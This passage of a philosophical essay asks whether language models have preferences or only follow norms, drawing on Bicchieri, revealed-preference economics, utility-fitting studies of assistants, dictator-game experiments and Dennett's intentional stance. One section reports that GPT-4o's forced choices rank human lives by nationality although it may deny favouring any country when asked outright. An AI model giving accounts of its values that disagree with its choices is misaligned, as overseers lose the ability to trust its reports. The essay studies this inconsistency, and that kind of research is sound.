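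Bicchieri says she would brush her teeth whatever other people did, but she would not ask for a salary that matched her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. Her preference about salary is conditional on what she expects others to do. A person can have a conditional preference without knowing it. Someone who tells the truth almost automatically may realize, when asked to imagine a world of habitual liars, that he would start lying there too.

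On this view, a desire to conform is a disposition that becomes visible when expectations fail, and people can act on it without deliberating. A model's quick, unreflective answer is therefore not evidence against such a desire. A mismatch between what a model recommends and what it does also does not show that it has no norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* explains that people's behaviour agrees with their normative beliefs only when they have the conditional preference and believe that others will conform.

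Bicchieri's conditions suggest an experiment in which the player learns what other people do and what they approve of. The table shows how a player who also wants the money would act under different motives.

| What the player learns | Follower of a social norm | Someone who shares on principle | Someone who copies the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people share equally and think one should | $50 | $50 | $50 |
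| Most people think one should share equally, but most keep everything | $0 | $50 | $0 |
| Most people share equally, but few think one should | $0 | $50 | $50 |

This experiment separates Bicchieri's kind of norm-following from both concern for others and a principle of sharing. It does not separate those two from each other, because someone who only wanted the stranger to gain would also give in every row. Text continuation looks most like the right-hand column, because a report of what most players gave is a good guide to what the next report will contain. A model that gave $50 in the first row and nothing in the other two would be harder to explain as text continuation, although its training text surely includes people who drop a norm once others stop caring about it.

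As with the tests in the previous section, the experiment reveals little if the model has no use for the money, because it has no self-interest to act on when the expectations fail. The penalties that make people comply may also be missing. A review of Bicchieri's later book *Norms in the Wild*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, asks whether people expect gossip, or exclusion from later exchanges, if they fail to share. A model in a one-off conversation faces neither, though Bicchieri accepts that some social norms are not enforced at all.

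People who don't want to do what a norm requires may also avoid situations where it applies. Bicchieri cites an anthropologist's report that the Ik, who were starving hunter-gatherers, hunted alone and in secret to avoid having to share, and repaired their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would later have to return. A norm of reciprocity shaped what they did, but an observer who counted acts of sharing would have seen very few.

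To show that a model wants to conform, an experimenter would need to see it change its methods to comply. Suppose the prompt says that a faulty payment machine always transfers $10 less than the dictator types and leaves the difference with the dictator. A player that habitually types the fair number would type 50, while one that wants a fair division and believes the prompt would type 60. The evidence of a desire would be stronger if the model also asked about the norm when it was unclear, and gave up something it otherwise pursued to comply. Whether all this would amount to wanting depends on the theory of preference.

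### Can a predictor want anything except to predict?

Some philosophers think that the way models are trained makes such experiments unnecessary. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that all of a model's training teaches it to predict tokens. Any implicit beliefs the model has are therefore about statistical correlations between tokens, and any implicit intention it has is to predict the missing token. Such a model could not want a division to be fair or a stranger to be better off.

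This argument assumes that a system's goals must concern whatever its training measured. Natural selection is a counterexample. It favoured animals that left more surviving offspring, but those animals want food and warmth, and most have no concept of how many descendants they will have. Training likewise keeps whatever mechanisms in the network lower the loss. A program separate from the network computes the loss, and it does not run when people use the trained model. A network can therefore predict well without representing prediction as a goal.

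Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, make a related point with a much simpler kind of model, which picks the next letter according to how often it followed the preceding letters in the training text. A model that ignores earlier letters produces gibberish, but one that looks at long enough stretches may reliably produce real words. That would be evidence that it is sensitive to how letters form words, even though it was trained only on letters. Similarly, a network trained on tokens may become sensitive to what people consider fair, because that helps to predict what they write.

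We would also need evidence that the network wants to predict. During pre-training the text is already fixed, so the network's guesses have no effect on what comes next. Pre-training therefore never favours a network that tries to make its predictions come true, for example by steering a conversation towards dull, repetitive text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also write that fine-tuning works in much the same way as pre-training, but this is not true of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has a different objective.

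None of this shows that training on text produces a preference for fairness. Representing what people consider fair lowers a network's loss on stories about sharing, just as representing what burglars consider worth stealing lowers its loss on stories about burglary. Pre-training rewards the network for representing both, but not for adopting either. If fairness has a special role in an assistant's choices, that role more likely comes from post-training.

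### Does a model only pass on the norms in its texts?

Someone could also accept that models are sensitive to norms but compare them to libraries, which can hold a book of etiquette without having manners. Lederman and Mahowald develop this view from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are a "cultural technology", like libraries and printing presses. They call it bibliotechnism, and define it as the claim that models are such a technology and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, the even split is a norm that people wrote down and the model passes on.

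Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model can still be like a library when it produces sentences, or is used in situations, that appear in no book. A photocopy has meaning because of its causal connection to a page that someone wrote. A program that replaces names in sentences might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has written it before, but it has meaning because its words come from human writing and the program preserves the grammar. More generally, a model can transmit a feature of its training text if it is causally sensitive to that feature. As a rough test, its output should have the feature if the training text does, and lack it otherwise. By this test, modern models are sensitive to whether text makes sense, since a model trained on gibberish would write gibberish.

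The same test works for norms. Suppose a model trained on stories about sharing offers equal splits in new games, while a model trained on stories in which people keep what they receive does not. The first model would be transmitting a norm from those stories, even in a game that no writer had described. A fair offer in an unfamiliar situation is therefore no evidence that the model has a norm of its own.

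Lederman and Mahowald describe a case that the library view has trouble explaining. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the reaction that ended the Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. If no text had ever used it for him, the model cannot have copied the reference. In a stronger version, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, so the things it names are also new. According to a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for something, and on the library view the model has no intentions.

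A defender of the library view can look for the intention in people instead. Lederman and Mahowald consider several candidates:

- The people who gave feedback in post-training might supply it, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without such training could perform the task too.
- The developers might supply it, but two teams could build the same model for different purposes, and it would be odd if only one team's model produced names that referred.
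- The user might supply it, but a random process could happen to generate the same prompt.
- The reader might supply it. They find this the most promising answer, but it risks giving linguistic meaning to a frog whose croak sounds like "rain" and reliably comes before wet weather.

They conclude that novel reference is some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They also have some sympathy for a defender who denies that the new names refer to anything.

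An intention to call Robespierre "Marion Starlight" is very different from a preference about money, and a system could have one without the other. But the case challenges the general step from "the model learned from texts" to "the model only passes on what was in them". A parallel case for norms would be a rule that appears in no text, which a model introduced for an invented situation and then kept following despite some disadvantage. Even that would be less convincing than the names, because the new rule might combine familiar ones, as the sentence about Plato combines familiar words. The link between "Marion Starlight" and Robespierre, however, was not in the training text in any form.

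### Whether "$50" is an offer at all

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models' outputs mean nothing, even in the borrowed sense that the library view allows. Their reason is that an expression's meaning on a given occasion depends on the speaker's intentions, and models lack the right kind of intention. If they are right, a model that produces "$50" has not made an offer, and one that produces "sharing is fair" has not stated a norm.

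They support the first premise with an example. Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone around her thinks she has said that a baseball bat is stuck there. They expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false, and if that is right, her intention determines what "bat" meant. They extend this to all language, because marks and sounds could in principle have endless interpretations, and something about the speaker has to select one. The intention need not be conscious, as long as an internal representation, such as Sita's concept of the animal, explains what she says.

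For the second premise, they point out that many tokens are not units of meaning, and that "bat" gets the same code whichever kind of bat the text is about. The same type of network can also learn from protein structures or brain scans, and they doubt that it can encode the fact that its numbers stand for words.

But the point about codes applies only to what enters the network. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, then combines the numbers for each token with those for the tokens around it, so its internal state at "bat" is different after a mention of caves than after a mention of cricket. Whether that difference amounts to having two concepts is an open question. It is at least a candidate for the kind of internal representation they require, and the shared code does not rule it out.

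Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reply to Lederman and Mahowald. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but entirely different meanings, and whose texts have the same statistical properties as ours. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights, so they conclude that models are sensitive to statistics and not to whether text makes sense. The same reasoning seems to apply to a photocopier, which would make identical copies of a page in English and the same page in the other language, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies usually have meaning. Their stronger point is that a copier preserves what an author wrote. A model recombines the words of many authors, and the authors' intentions may not survive that.

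Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion about meaning matters less for preferences than for norms. An experimenter can connect a model to a payment system so that the token "50" sends $50 to a stranger, whatever the token means. Animals choose between foods without saying anything, and most of us would call those choices preferences. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, researchers can't use a model's stated reasons as evidence, but they can still use its choices. Ruling out other-regarding preferences would require the stronger claim that models represent nothing beyond tokens, since a system has to represent a stranger to want the stranger to gain.

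### People absorb norms too

Children also learn norms from what others say. A girl who often hears "share with your brother" may grow into a woman who likes to share, and nobody calls her preference fake just because she learned it from her parents. If learning a preference from other people's norms disqualified it, most human preferences about fairness and politeness would be disqualified too. The origin of a model's preferences therefore cannot by itself show that they are not preferences.

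That answers the argument from origin, but it does not show that models acquire preferences the way people do. Rathje (2024), in *Learning When Not to Measure*, accepts that people absorb biased traditions and give in to peer pressure, but argues that they can also reason independently and break with a harmful culture. Language model training imitates only the cultural learning and the social feedback. Rathje adds that people learn the reasons for ethical behaviour through explicit explanation, but this contrast is weak, because models also train on books and websites full of explanations of why one should share. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model can use such reasons to reject a norm that its training favoured, and Rathje allows that this ability might emerge without anyone designing it.

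A deeper difference is that humans have bodily needs. A newborn wants milk and warmth before anyone could teach it a norm. When a child later learns norms about sharing, they restrict wants the child already has, so a hungry boy who gives away half his biscuit shows that the norm has some force. Babies also become attached to particular people before they can understand a rule about kindness, so human concern for others has at least one source apart from norms.

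Before training, a network has random weights and no wants for a norm to restrict. Whatever it later does about money, fairness or strangers comes from training, and in pre-training the norms and the examples of kindness come from the same text. A researcher studying people can assume that concern for others and respect for norms are distinct and look for situations where they conflict, but a researcher studying a model first has to show that they are distinct.

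A child also has to give something up when learning to share. The boy with the biscuit goes without half of it and sees how pleased his sister is. In pre-training, a network receives descriptions of such scenes and a score for how well it predicts them. Post-training adds something like praise, but the model still gives up nothing when it learns to say that it would share.

Even so, a model's lack of bodily needs does not settle whether it has preferences. People have many preferences that no bodily need explains. Someone may like opera, for example, or want strangers to treat each other fairly after she dies. A model might have acquired preferences like these without ever having had the simpler ones that come from bodily needs.

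## Preference as a pattern of choice: the revealed-preference view

In economics, the revealed-preference view is that to prefer A to B is to choose A when B is available. This is the least demanding theory of preference, and it requires no bodily needs, feelings or internal states. On this view, a system that regularly gives away $50 when it could keep $100 prefers giving the $50. In the view's strict, behaviourist form, "preference" is only a name for a pattern in someone's choices.

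### Samuelson's consistency condition

Not every series of choices reveals a preference. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed a condition that the choices have to meet: someone who chooses A when B is available must never choose B when A is available.

Suppose a dictator can split $100 evenly with a stranger or keep it all, and she splits it evenly. The experimenter then adds a third option, $80 for her and $20 for the stranger, and she keeps the whole $100. Her first choice reveals a preference for the even split over keeping everything, and her second reveals the opposite, because the even split was still available. She would have met the condition if she had picked the new option.

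GPT-4o's hundred even splits hardly test this condition, because every game offered the same options. The condition is also too strict for a program that draws its answers at random. A model that usually answers "50" but sometimes "0" will eventually violate it. Researchers therefore offer models many different choices and look for consistency in how often they pick each option.

### From pairwise choices to utilities

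Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 assistants in this way. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. In each prompt, they gave the model two outcomes, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and, in most experiments, ran each prompt ten times.

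They then gave every outcome a fitted utility, using a method that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome *x* as a random quantity that follows a bell curve with mean *μ_x* and variance *σ_x*². The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is then

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ_x* − *μ_y*) / √(*σ_x*² + *σ_y*²)).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 0.5 at zero, about 0.84 at one and about 0.98 at two. A computer searches for the means and variances that bring these probabilities closest to the observed frequencies.

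Suppose a model picks a horse over a kayak 84 per cent of the time, and the kayak over $10 equally often. If every variance is 0.5, means of 2 for the horse, 1 for the kayak and 0 for the $10 reproduce both figures. They also predict that the model will pick the horse over the $10 about 98 per cent of the time, which the researcher can check against answers not used in the fit. If the model usually picks the $10 over the horse, its choices form a cycle, and no set of means can match all three comparisons.

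Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' held-out choices were easier to predict. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random choices. In open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models.

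The accuracy check is fairly lenient, since a prediction counts as correct if it identifies the outcome the model picks more often. A prediction that the model will pick an outcome 98 per cent of the time is counted as correct even if the true figure is 60 per cent. The answers also have no consequences, because nobody receives the outcomes the model picks. Mazeika and colleagues accordingly describe their main method as eliciting stated preferences, not revealed ones. A behaviourist can still treat writing "A" as a choice, though only of what to write.

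When a comparison was close, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models expressing indifference, and averaging over the two orders of the outcomes did improve the predictions. But averaging also produces a tie when a model ignores the outcomes and isn't comparing them at all.

### How stable the choices are

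Mazeika and colleagues repeated the comparisons for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different option labels, and in the middle of long software tasks. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found much less stability when they put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved answers by more than one standard deviation of the differences between countries in the human data. In another experiment, models compared job applicants' cover letters that expressed different cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before the rating considerably changed several of their apparent preferences.

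These findings are compatible. A list that includes both a kayak and the devastation of the Earth contains many very different outcomes, and small changes of wording are unlikely to reverse how a model ranks them. Answers to a survey question are much closer together. A high correlation across 500 varied outcomes is therefore weak evidence that a model consistently ranks a few similar ones, such as $40 and $50 for a stranger.

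### Estimating inequality aversion from offers

Cook and colleagues used revealed preference to study how language models divide money. They first tested the models with the pie game, in which one player divides a pot into two parts and the other chooses which part to take. An even split is the best choice for both a selfish player and a fair one, and the models offered close to half. In the dictator game, where selfishness and fairness conflict, most of the models still favoured roughly even splits.

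Cook and colleagues then fitted Fehr and Schmidt's formula, with random noise added, to the offers. For eight of the nine models they could estimate, the weight on being ahead of the other player was between about 1.5 and 3.7, converted from the logarithms they report. Llama 4 Maverick's was about 0.2, and Gemma 3 had no estimate because its offers never varied. For comparison, they cite human averages of about 0.4 and 0.5 for the formula's two weights. They conclude that most models are more averse to inequality than people are.

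Those numbers are strange if read literally, because a player whose weight on being ahead is above one would throw away a dollar of their own just to reduce their lead, even if nobody else gained. A simpler explanation is that the money has little effect on the models' choices, which would appear in the formula as a very large aversion to inequality.

Cook and colleagues regard the models' preferences as consistent because the size of the pot made almost no difference and because they judge the noise small. But the noise isn't negligible, since the estimates for Phi 4 imply an even split only about 42 per cent of the time if offers come in tenths of the pot.

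### What changes the offers

The next table shows offers estimated from Cook and colleagues' regressions, for prompts that did not ask for reasons. The model either advised the dictator or played the dictator itself. When it played, the instructions referred to either "Player A" or "you".

| Model | Advising the dictator | Playing "Player A" | Playing as "you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
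| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |

A norm about roles could explain the advisers' low offers, but it doesn't easily explain the difference between the last two columns, because the model is the dictator in both. Both Mistral models offered much less in the "you" version, even though the user is the recipient there and a model trained to please users should offer more.

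Disguising the game had a larger effect. In one version, a currency trader may offer an institutional buyer a discount on a position worth $100,000, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full price. The payoffs are the same as in the dictator game, yet both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero. Disguises generally moved the models towards keeping everything.

Asking models to play a character usually had little effect. Cook and colleagues took 60 fictional people from a dataset modelled on the US population and collected about 25,000 answers per model. The choice of character explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6 per cent for every other model. Gemma 3 gave nothing when it played as "you" without a character. It gave more when it played a character, though the increase was smaller if the character had studied business, education or a technical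 subject.

They also altered the models' internal states directly. They ran a model on pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, such as "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and "You are a fair and equitable agent", and recorded the difference in its internal activity, called a control vector. Adding a multiple of this vector while the model played the dictator game moved its offers towards zero or half, depending on the multiple's sign. At extreme settings, even Gemma 3 made equal splits. The vector came from the currency version of the game, so its effect carried over to a different wording. But "fair and equitable" could refer to an equal outcome or to a standard of conduct, and the result doesn't show which the model responds to.

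### A harder test of consistency

Cook and colleagues also gave the models a job-search problem. Each day an unemployed worker receives a benefit and one wage offer, and anyone who accepts an offer earns that wage every day from then on. The prompt states the average wage, how much wages vary and the daily chance of dying. A consistent player never accepts a wage below the benefit, and accepts every wage above some threshold and refuses every wage below it. The threshold reveals the player's discount factor, the fraction of a dollar's value that remains after a day's delay.

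Nearly all the models accepted some wages below the benefit. Gemma 3, one of the larger models in this test, almost always had a clear threshold, while the smallest, Mistral v0.3, accepted nearly everything. Some thresholds matched no discount factor. The regressions include 1,080 thresholds but only 874 discount factors for Gemma 3, and 618 thresholds but only 273 discount factors for Phi 4 Reasoning Plus.

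The average discount factors mostly lay between 0.2 and 0.8. Even at a daily factor of 0.8, a dollar due in a month is worth about a tenth of a cent today, and no ordinary person is that impatient. Changing the story from selling a financial asset to looking for a job raised Mistral Small 3.1's estimated factor by 0.46 and lowered Phi 4's by 0.38. Characters had almost no effect, and a control vector for attitudes to risk changed Phi 4's apparent patience but not Gemma 3's.

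A clear wage threshold is weak evidence of patience or impatience, because a model that accepted every wage above the average would also have one. The estimation would then assign a discount factor to a model that was following a rule of thumb.

### A taste for equality or for conformity

A model that ranks equal outcomes highest makes the same choices as one that ranks compliance with a norm highest, as long as the norm prescribes equality. On the behaviourist view, the two models then have the same preference, and it makes no sense to ask which of them really cares about equality. Cook and colleagues fitted inequality aversion to their models' offers, but they could have fitted norm sensitivity instead. They acknowledge that in the dictator game, Fehr and Schmidt's formula can account for "essentially any observed behavior".

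On this view too, explaining a model's output as text continuation is compatible with saying the model has preferences. A base model has preferences if its continuations are consistent enough, since the theory applies regardless of how a system produces its choices.

A behaviourist can distinguish a preference for equality from conformity to a norm by changing the norm while keeping the payoffs fixed. The currency disguise is a rough version of this experiment. No norm requires traders to give discounts to institutions, so a conformist should offer nothing, but an inequality-averse player faces the same payoffs as before. Offers fell, which suggests conformity. But the disguise also changed the vocabulary and the kind of recipient, and Cook and colleagues think it worked partly by steering the models away from what they had learned about dictator games.

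Such experiments also make the consistency condition harder to apply. Krupka and Weber's standard and bully games allow the same final divisions of money. A dictator who leaves the other player $4 in the standard game and $5 in the bully game violates Samuelson's condition if the options are divisions of money, but not if giving $4 and taking $1 count as different options even though both leave the other player $4.

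The economist Amartya Sen described a similar case. A polite guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. Her choices are inconsistent if we describe her options only as "an apple" and "nothing", but they make sense once we know the norm against taking the last apple.

The researcher has to decide whether taking an apple and taking the last apple are the same option, because the guest's choices can't settle it. If options are described finely enough, no two bowls offer the same ones, so nobody can be inconsistent. The revealed-preference view can therefore separate conformity from a taste for equality, but only if the researcher has identified a norm in some other way.

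### Rankings of lives by nationality

The strongest case for a gap between a model's preferences and its norms comes from comparisons of human lives. A widely shared norm holds that lives have equal worth whatever a person's nationality. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes involving different numbers of lives in different countries, and fitted a curve for each country *X*:

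*U_X*(*N*) = *a_X* ln(*N*) + *b_X*.

Here *N* is the number of lives, *a_X* measures how quickly utility grows with that number, and *b_X* raises or lowers the whole curve. Comparing the curves for two countries gives an exchange rate, the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as one life in the other. For GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States had the same utility as one in Japan. Lives in the United States ranked below lives in China, which ranked below lives in Pakistan. Mazeika and colleagues remark that the same model may deny favouring any country if asked outright.

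These exchange rates depend heavily on the curves. If two countries have the same *a*, the rate between them is exp((*b_j* − *b_i*)/*a*), which reaches ten when the difference in *b* is 2.3 times *a*. The rate can be that high because the model strongly favours one country, or because the number of lives has little effect on its answers, which makes *a* small. In the second case, "ten American lives for one Japanese life" would mostly reflect the model's insensitivity to numbers.

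Khan and colleagues tested whether the ranking depends on forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same eleven countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and it chose that answer for every pair. When they removed the middle option, a ranking of countries reappeared. They averaged the ratings instead of computing exchange rates, so their experiment does not test the ten-to-one figure directly. They argue that the ranking depends heavily on how the question is asked.

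The neutral answers do not show that the forced ranking is noise. An indifferent model should favour each country about equally often when results are averaged over both orders, and GPT-4o did not. The two results are also consistent with Samuelson's condition, because the neutral answer was unavailable in the forced version. A player who would rather not discriminate, but leans towards one country if made to choose, would give both sets of answers.

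On that interpretation, the model has a norm of equal worth and a preference that conflicts with it. But the training text could produce both patterns. People who write explicitly about the value of human life usually say that all lives are equal, so "No preference" is a likely continuation when the prompt offers it. When the prompt rules it out, the answer depends on weaker associations, such as which countries appear in appeals for aid or how writers describe the people of those countries. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities, and suggest that overlapping training data is the reason. The nationality ranking may also come from training data.

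A ranking learned from text could still be a preference. The rankings show that a model's choices can depart from a norm it endorses, but not that the model has a preference independent of everything it learned from text. To establish that, researchers would need to test whether the ranking appears in the base model and whether it persists when the training text changes.

A behaviourist cannot say much more about the conflict between the model's neutral answers and its forced ones, because both are choices. We would need some other reason to call the neutral answers the model's norm and the forced ones its preference, such as evidence that the neutral answers suppress an inclination the model has throughout.

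### Choices depend on beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that a choice reveals a preference only if we know what the person believes. Romeo could have lived with Juliet, but his suicide does not show that he preferred death to a life with her, because he believed she was dead. Sen gives an example in which the options themselves change what someone believes. A man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, he goes home because of what he has learned about his host, although he likes tea as much as before.

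This problem arises in Cook and colleagues' experiment. Phi 4 explained its offer of 40 per cent as though it would lose the money if the other player refused. If it believed that, and expected the other player to accept 40 per cent for certain but 10 per cent only half the time, then offering 40 per cent would earn it 60 per cent of the pot, while offering 10 per cent would earn it 45 per cent on average. The same offer would then reveal a preference for money, and the estimate of inequality aversion would be wrong. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant, noted that it would keep the whole pot if the other player refused, yet justified an offer of 45 per cent partly on the grounds that it gave both sides a reason to accept.

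A behaviourist can reply that choices also reveal beliefs. An experimenter could let the model bet on what happens after a refusal, and infer its belief from the odds it accepts. But a bet reveals a belief only if the bettor wants to win, so the experimenter has to estimate beliefs and preferences together. Since the model may not value the stakes, the experimenter has no reliable estimate of either from which to infer the other.

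In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real states that explain behaviour, much as electrons are real and explain what physicists observe. They reject the assumption that preferences are nothing more than choices. Their main opponents are the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who hold that only choices can test an economic theory, and that two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory.

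Dietrich and List reply that a theory can be about more than its evidence. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots to learn how people lived, so their theories are not only about pots. The evidence available to a science also grows over time, so economists have no reason to exclude what people say or what goes on in their brains. We can therefore treat choices as evidence of preferences without taking them to be the preferences.

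Sometimes, however, there is no further fact to discover beyond the evidence. Dietrich and List point out that many utility functions fit the same choices equally well, differing only in their zero point and unit, and that most economists think there is no fact about which one is correct. The dispute over the $50 depends partly on whether equality and conformity differ only in this way. In people the difference evidently goes further, because the two motives lead to different choices when the norm changes. It is less obvious that there is any further difference in a model that has only ever faced one norm.

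Hausman would put preferences closer to familiar objects like tables and chairs than to theoretical entities like electrons, since everyone already explains behaviour by beliefs and desires. That may be a good reply to doubts about human preferences, but we can't assume it works for language models, because whether they have beliefs and desires is the question at issue.

Behaviourists have another answer to the many mentalists who are functionalists, and so define a preference by what causes it and what it does. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that functionalist hypotheses of the kind Dietrich and List favour reduce to claims about which inputs lead to which outputs. If so, saying that GPT-4o has a real preference for equality adds nothing to a full account of what it would do in every game.

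This reply strengthens behaviourism by making it less strict. It counts all the choices a model would make, not only those it has made, and so includes choices under norms that no experimenter has yet tried. Language models suit this approach better than people do, because a researcher can test the same model on thousands of variations without its remembering any of them. But the researcher can also examine the network for what produces the choices, and a behaviourist has to explain why nothing found there could ever count as evidence of what the model prefers.

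## Preference as the best interpretation of behaviour: the intentional stance

Phi 4's offer of 40 per cent could come from a taste for equality or from a mistaken belief about what happens after a refusal. Interpretationists handle this ambiguity by attributing beliefs and desires together. On their view, a system has a desire if that desire belongs to the best overall account of its behaviour. Like behaviourists, they rely on behaviour as evidence, but they take a desire to help explain a whole pattern of behaviour rather than merely name particular choices.

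### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we ignore the physics and assume that the system works as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants according to those beliefs.

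Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, repeat Dennett's example of a chess program. An opponent can get a usable prediction at once by assuming that the program "wants" to protect its queen and "believes" that a bishop is under threat, whereas nobody could play against it by working out what its circuits will do.

In a 1981 passage quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Dennett wrote that a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He saw that this might count too many things as believers. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by saying that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, but we could already predict that from its being a heavy piece of furniture. A desire counts only if attributing it yields reliable predictions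 that a simpler description misses. Lederman and Mahowald draw a similar contrast between people, whose behaviour we predict efficiently by talking about their attitudes, and apples, for which such talk adds nothing.

By this test, GPT-4o's hundred even splits are poor evidence of a desire. The rule "it answers 50" predicts all of them and is simpler than any explanation based on fairness. To be the better interpretation, the fairness explanation would have to predict what the model does when the game changes.

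### Real patterns

In his essay "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett explains how a convenient way of predicting a system could also tell us what it really wants. He argues that a pattern in some data is real, even if imperfect, if it allows a description shorter than a list of every item. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* says that such patterns predict behaviour "unusually well (but not perfectly) for how simple they are".

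Suppose a model plays 100 dictator games and can offer any multiple of $10 from $0 to $100. With eleven possible offers per game, listing them all takes 100 × log₂ 11, or about 346 bits. If 90 of the offers are $50 and the other ten are scattered evenly over the remaining amounts, someone who knows this needs only about 80 bits to record the results. The pattern saves about 266 bits, minus the bits needed to state it, even though it fails one time in ten.

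Dennett also imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. They would foresee each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he ordered shares, but would miss the fact that countless other movements would have placed the same order. A researcher who has a network's weights is in much the same position. Running the network gives the exact probability of every next token, but it does not show which changes to the prompt would leave the offer the same.

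Two observers can find different patterns in the same data, one simple with many exceptions and the other complicated with few. Dennett thought that both might win money by betting on their predictions, and that there need be no further fact about which of them is right.

### Attributing attitudes together

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can't attribute attitudes one at a time. Carrying an umbrella shows that a man wants to stay dry only if he also believes that it may rain and that umbrellas keep rain off. An interpreter therefore has to attribute a whole set of attitudes and presume that they are mostly coherent and that the beliefs are mostly true. Without this presumption of rationality, any behaviour would fit any desire, given strange enough beliefs.

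The dictator game is a good illustration. A player who wants the stranger to gain, and wants nothing else, gives away all $100. To get an offer of $50, the interpreter has to add that the player also wants money, and that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. One formula for such a player who gives *g* dollars is

*U*(*g*) = √(100 − *g*) + √*g*,

which is highest at *g* = 50. Similarly, a desire to be fair predicts nothing until we add a belief about what people consider fair.

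Interpreters of people and animals know roughly where to begin. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating as reasonable first guesses about an animal's drives, and notes that we have no comparable list for language models. In pure conversation there is also little difference between what a model does and what it says. An interpreter can weigh a man's promise to share money against his later decision to keep it, but when a model types "50" in answer to how much it would share, that answer is the only evidence.

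The presumption of rationality can also fail. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein explain that, for an interpretationist, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. But a language model might represent the world quite well while its behaviour is, they write, "too disorganized and happenstance" to reveal any beliefs or desires. Gemini 2.0 Flash's greater generosity in "BTC" than in "Bitcoin" is disorganized in this way, since no sensible set of attitudes would produce it.

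### Three interpretations of the $50

Three interpretations fit a model that gives $50 in the ordinary game. On the generous interpretation, it wants the stranger to gain and also wants money, as in the formula above. On the fairness interpretation, it wants to do what people think is fair and to keep whatever fairness allows. On the text interpretation, it predicts how texts like the prompt usually continue. The table shows what each interpretation implies when the prompt changes.

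| Situation | Wants the stranger to gain | Wants to do what people think fair | Predicts typical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| The dictator earned the $100 | $50 | $0 | Usually less than $50 |
| The stranger asks for nothing | $50 | $0 | Divided between nothing and a gift |
| Local custom gives strangers $80 | $50 | $80 | Usually $80 |
| Nobody will ever see the choice | $50 | $50 | Often less than $50 |

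As in Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's example, earning the money changes what is fair but not the payoffs, so the fair player stops giving but the generous player keeps giving. A text predictor's offers should fall too, because writers probably describe people sharing wages with strangers less often than they describe people sharing a windfall.

A stranger who asks for nothing would still be better off with $50. A player who wanted her to get what she asks for would keep the money, but that is different from wanting her to be better off. Ordinary fairness lets people waive a claim, so the fair player keeps everything. The outcome in a story is harder to predict, because a giver in a story often insists on giving.

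If the prompt describes a town whose custom is to give strangers $80, a fair player who belongs to the town follows the custom. A text predictor probably does the same, since texts that mention a custom often go on to show someone following it. The two interpretations predict different behaviour when the choice is secret. Secrecy changes neither what is fair nor what the stranger gains, so a fair player would still give $80, but a text predictor would probably give less, because many texts about secret choices, including the economic literature on evasion, describe people doing so.

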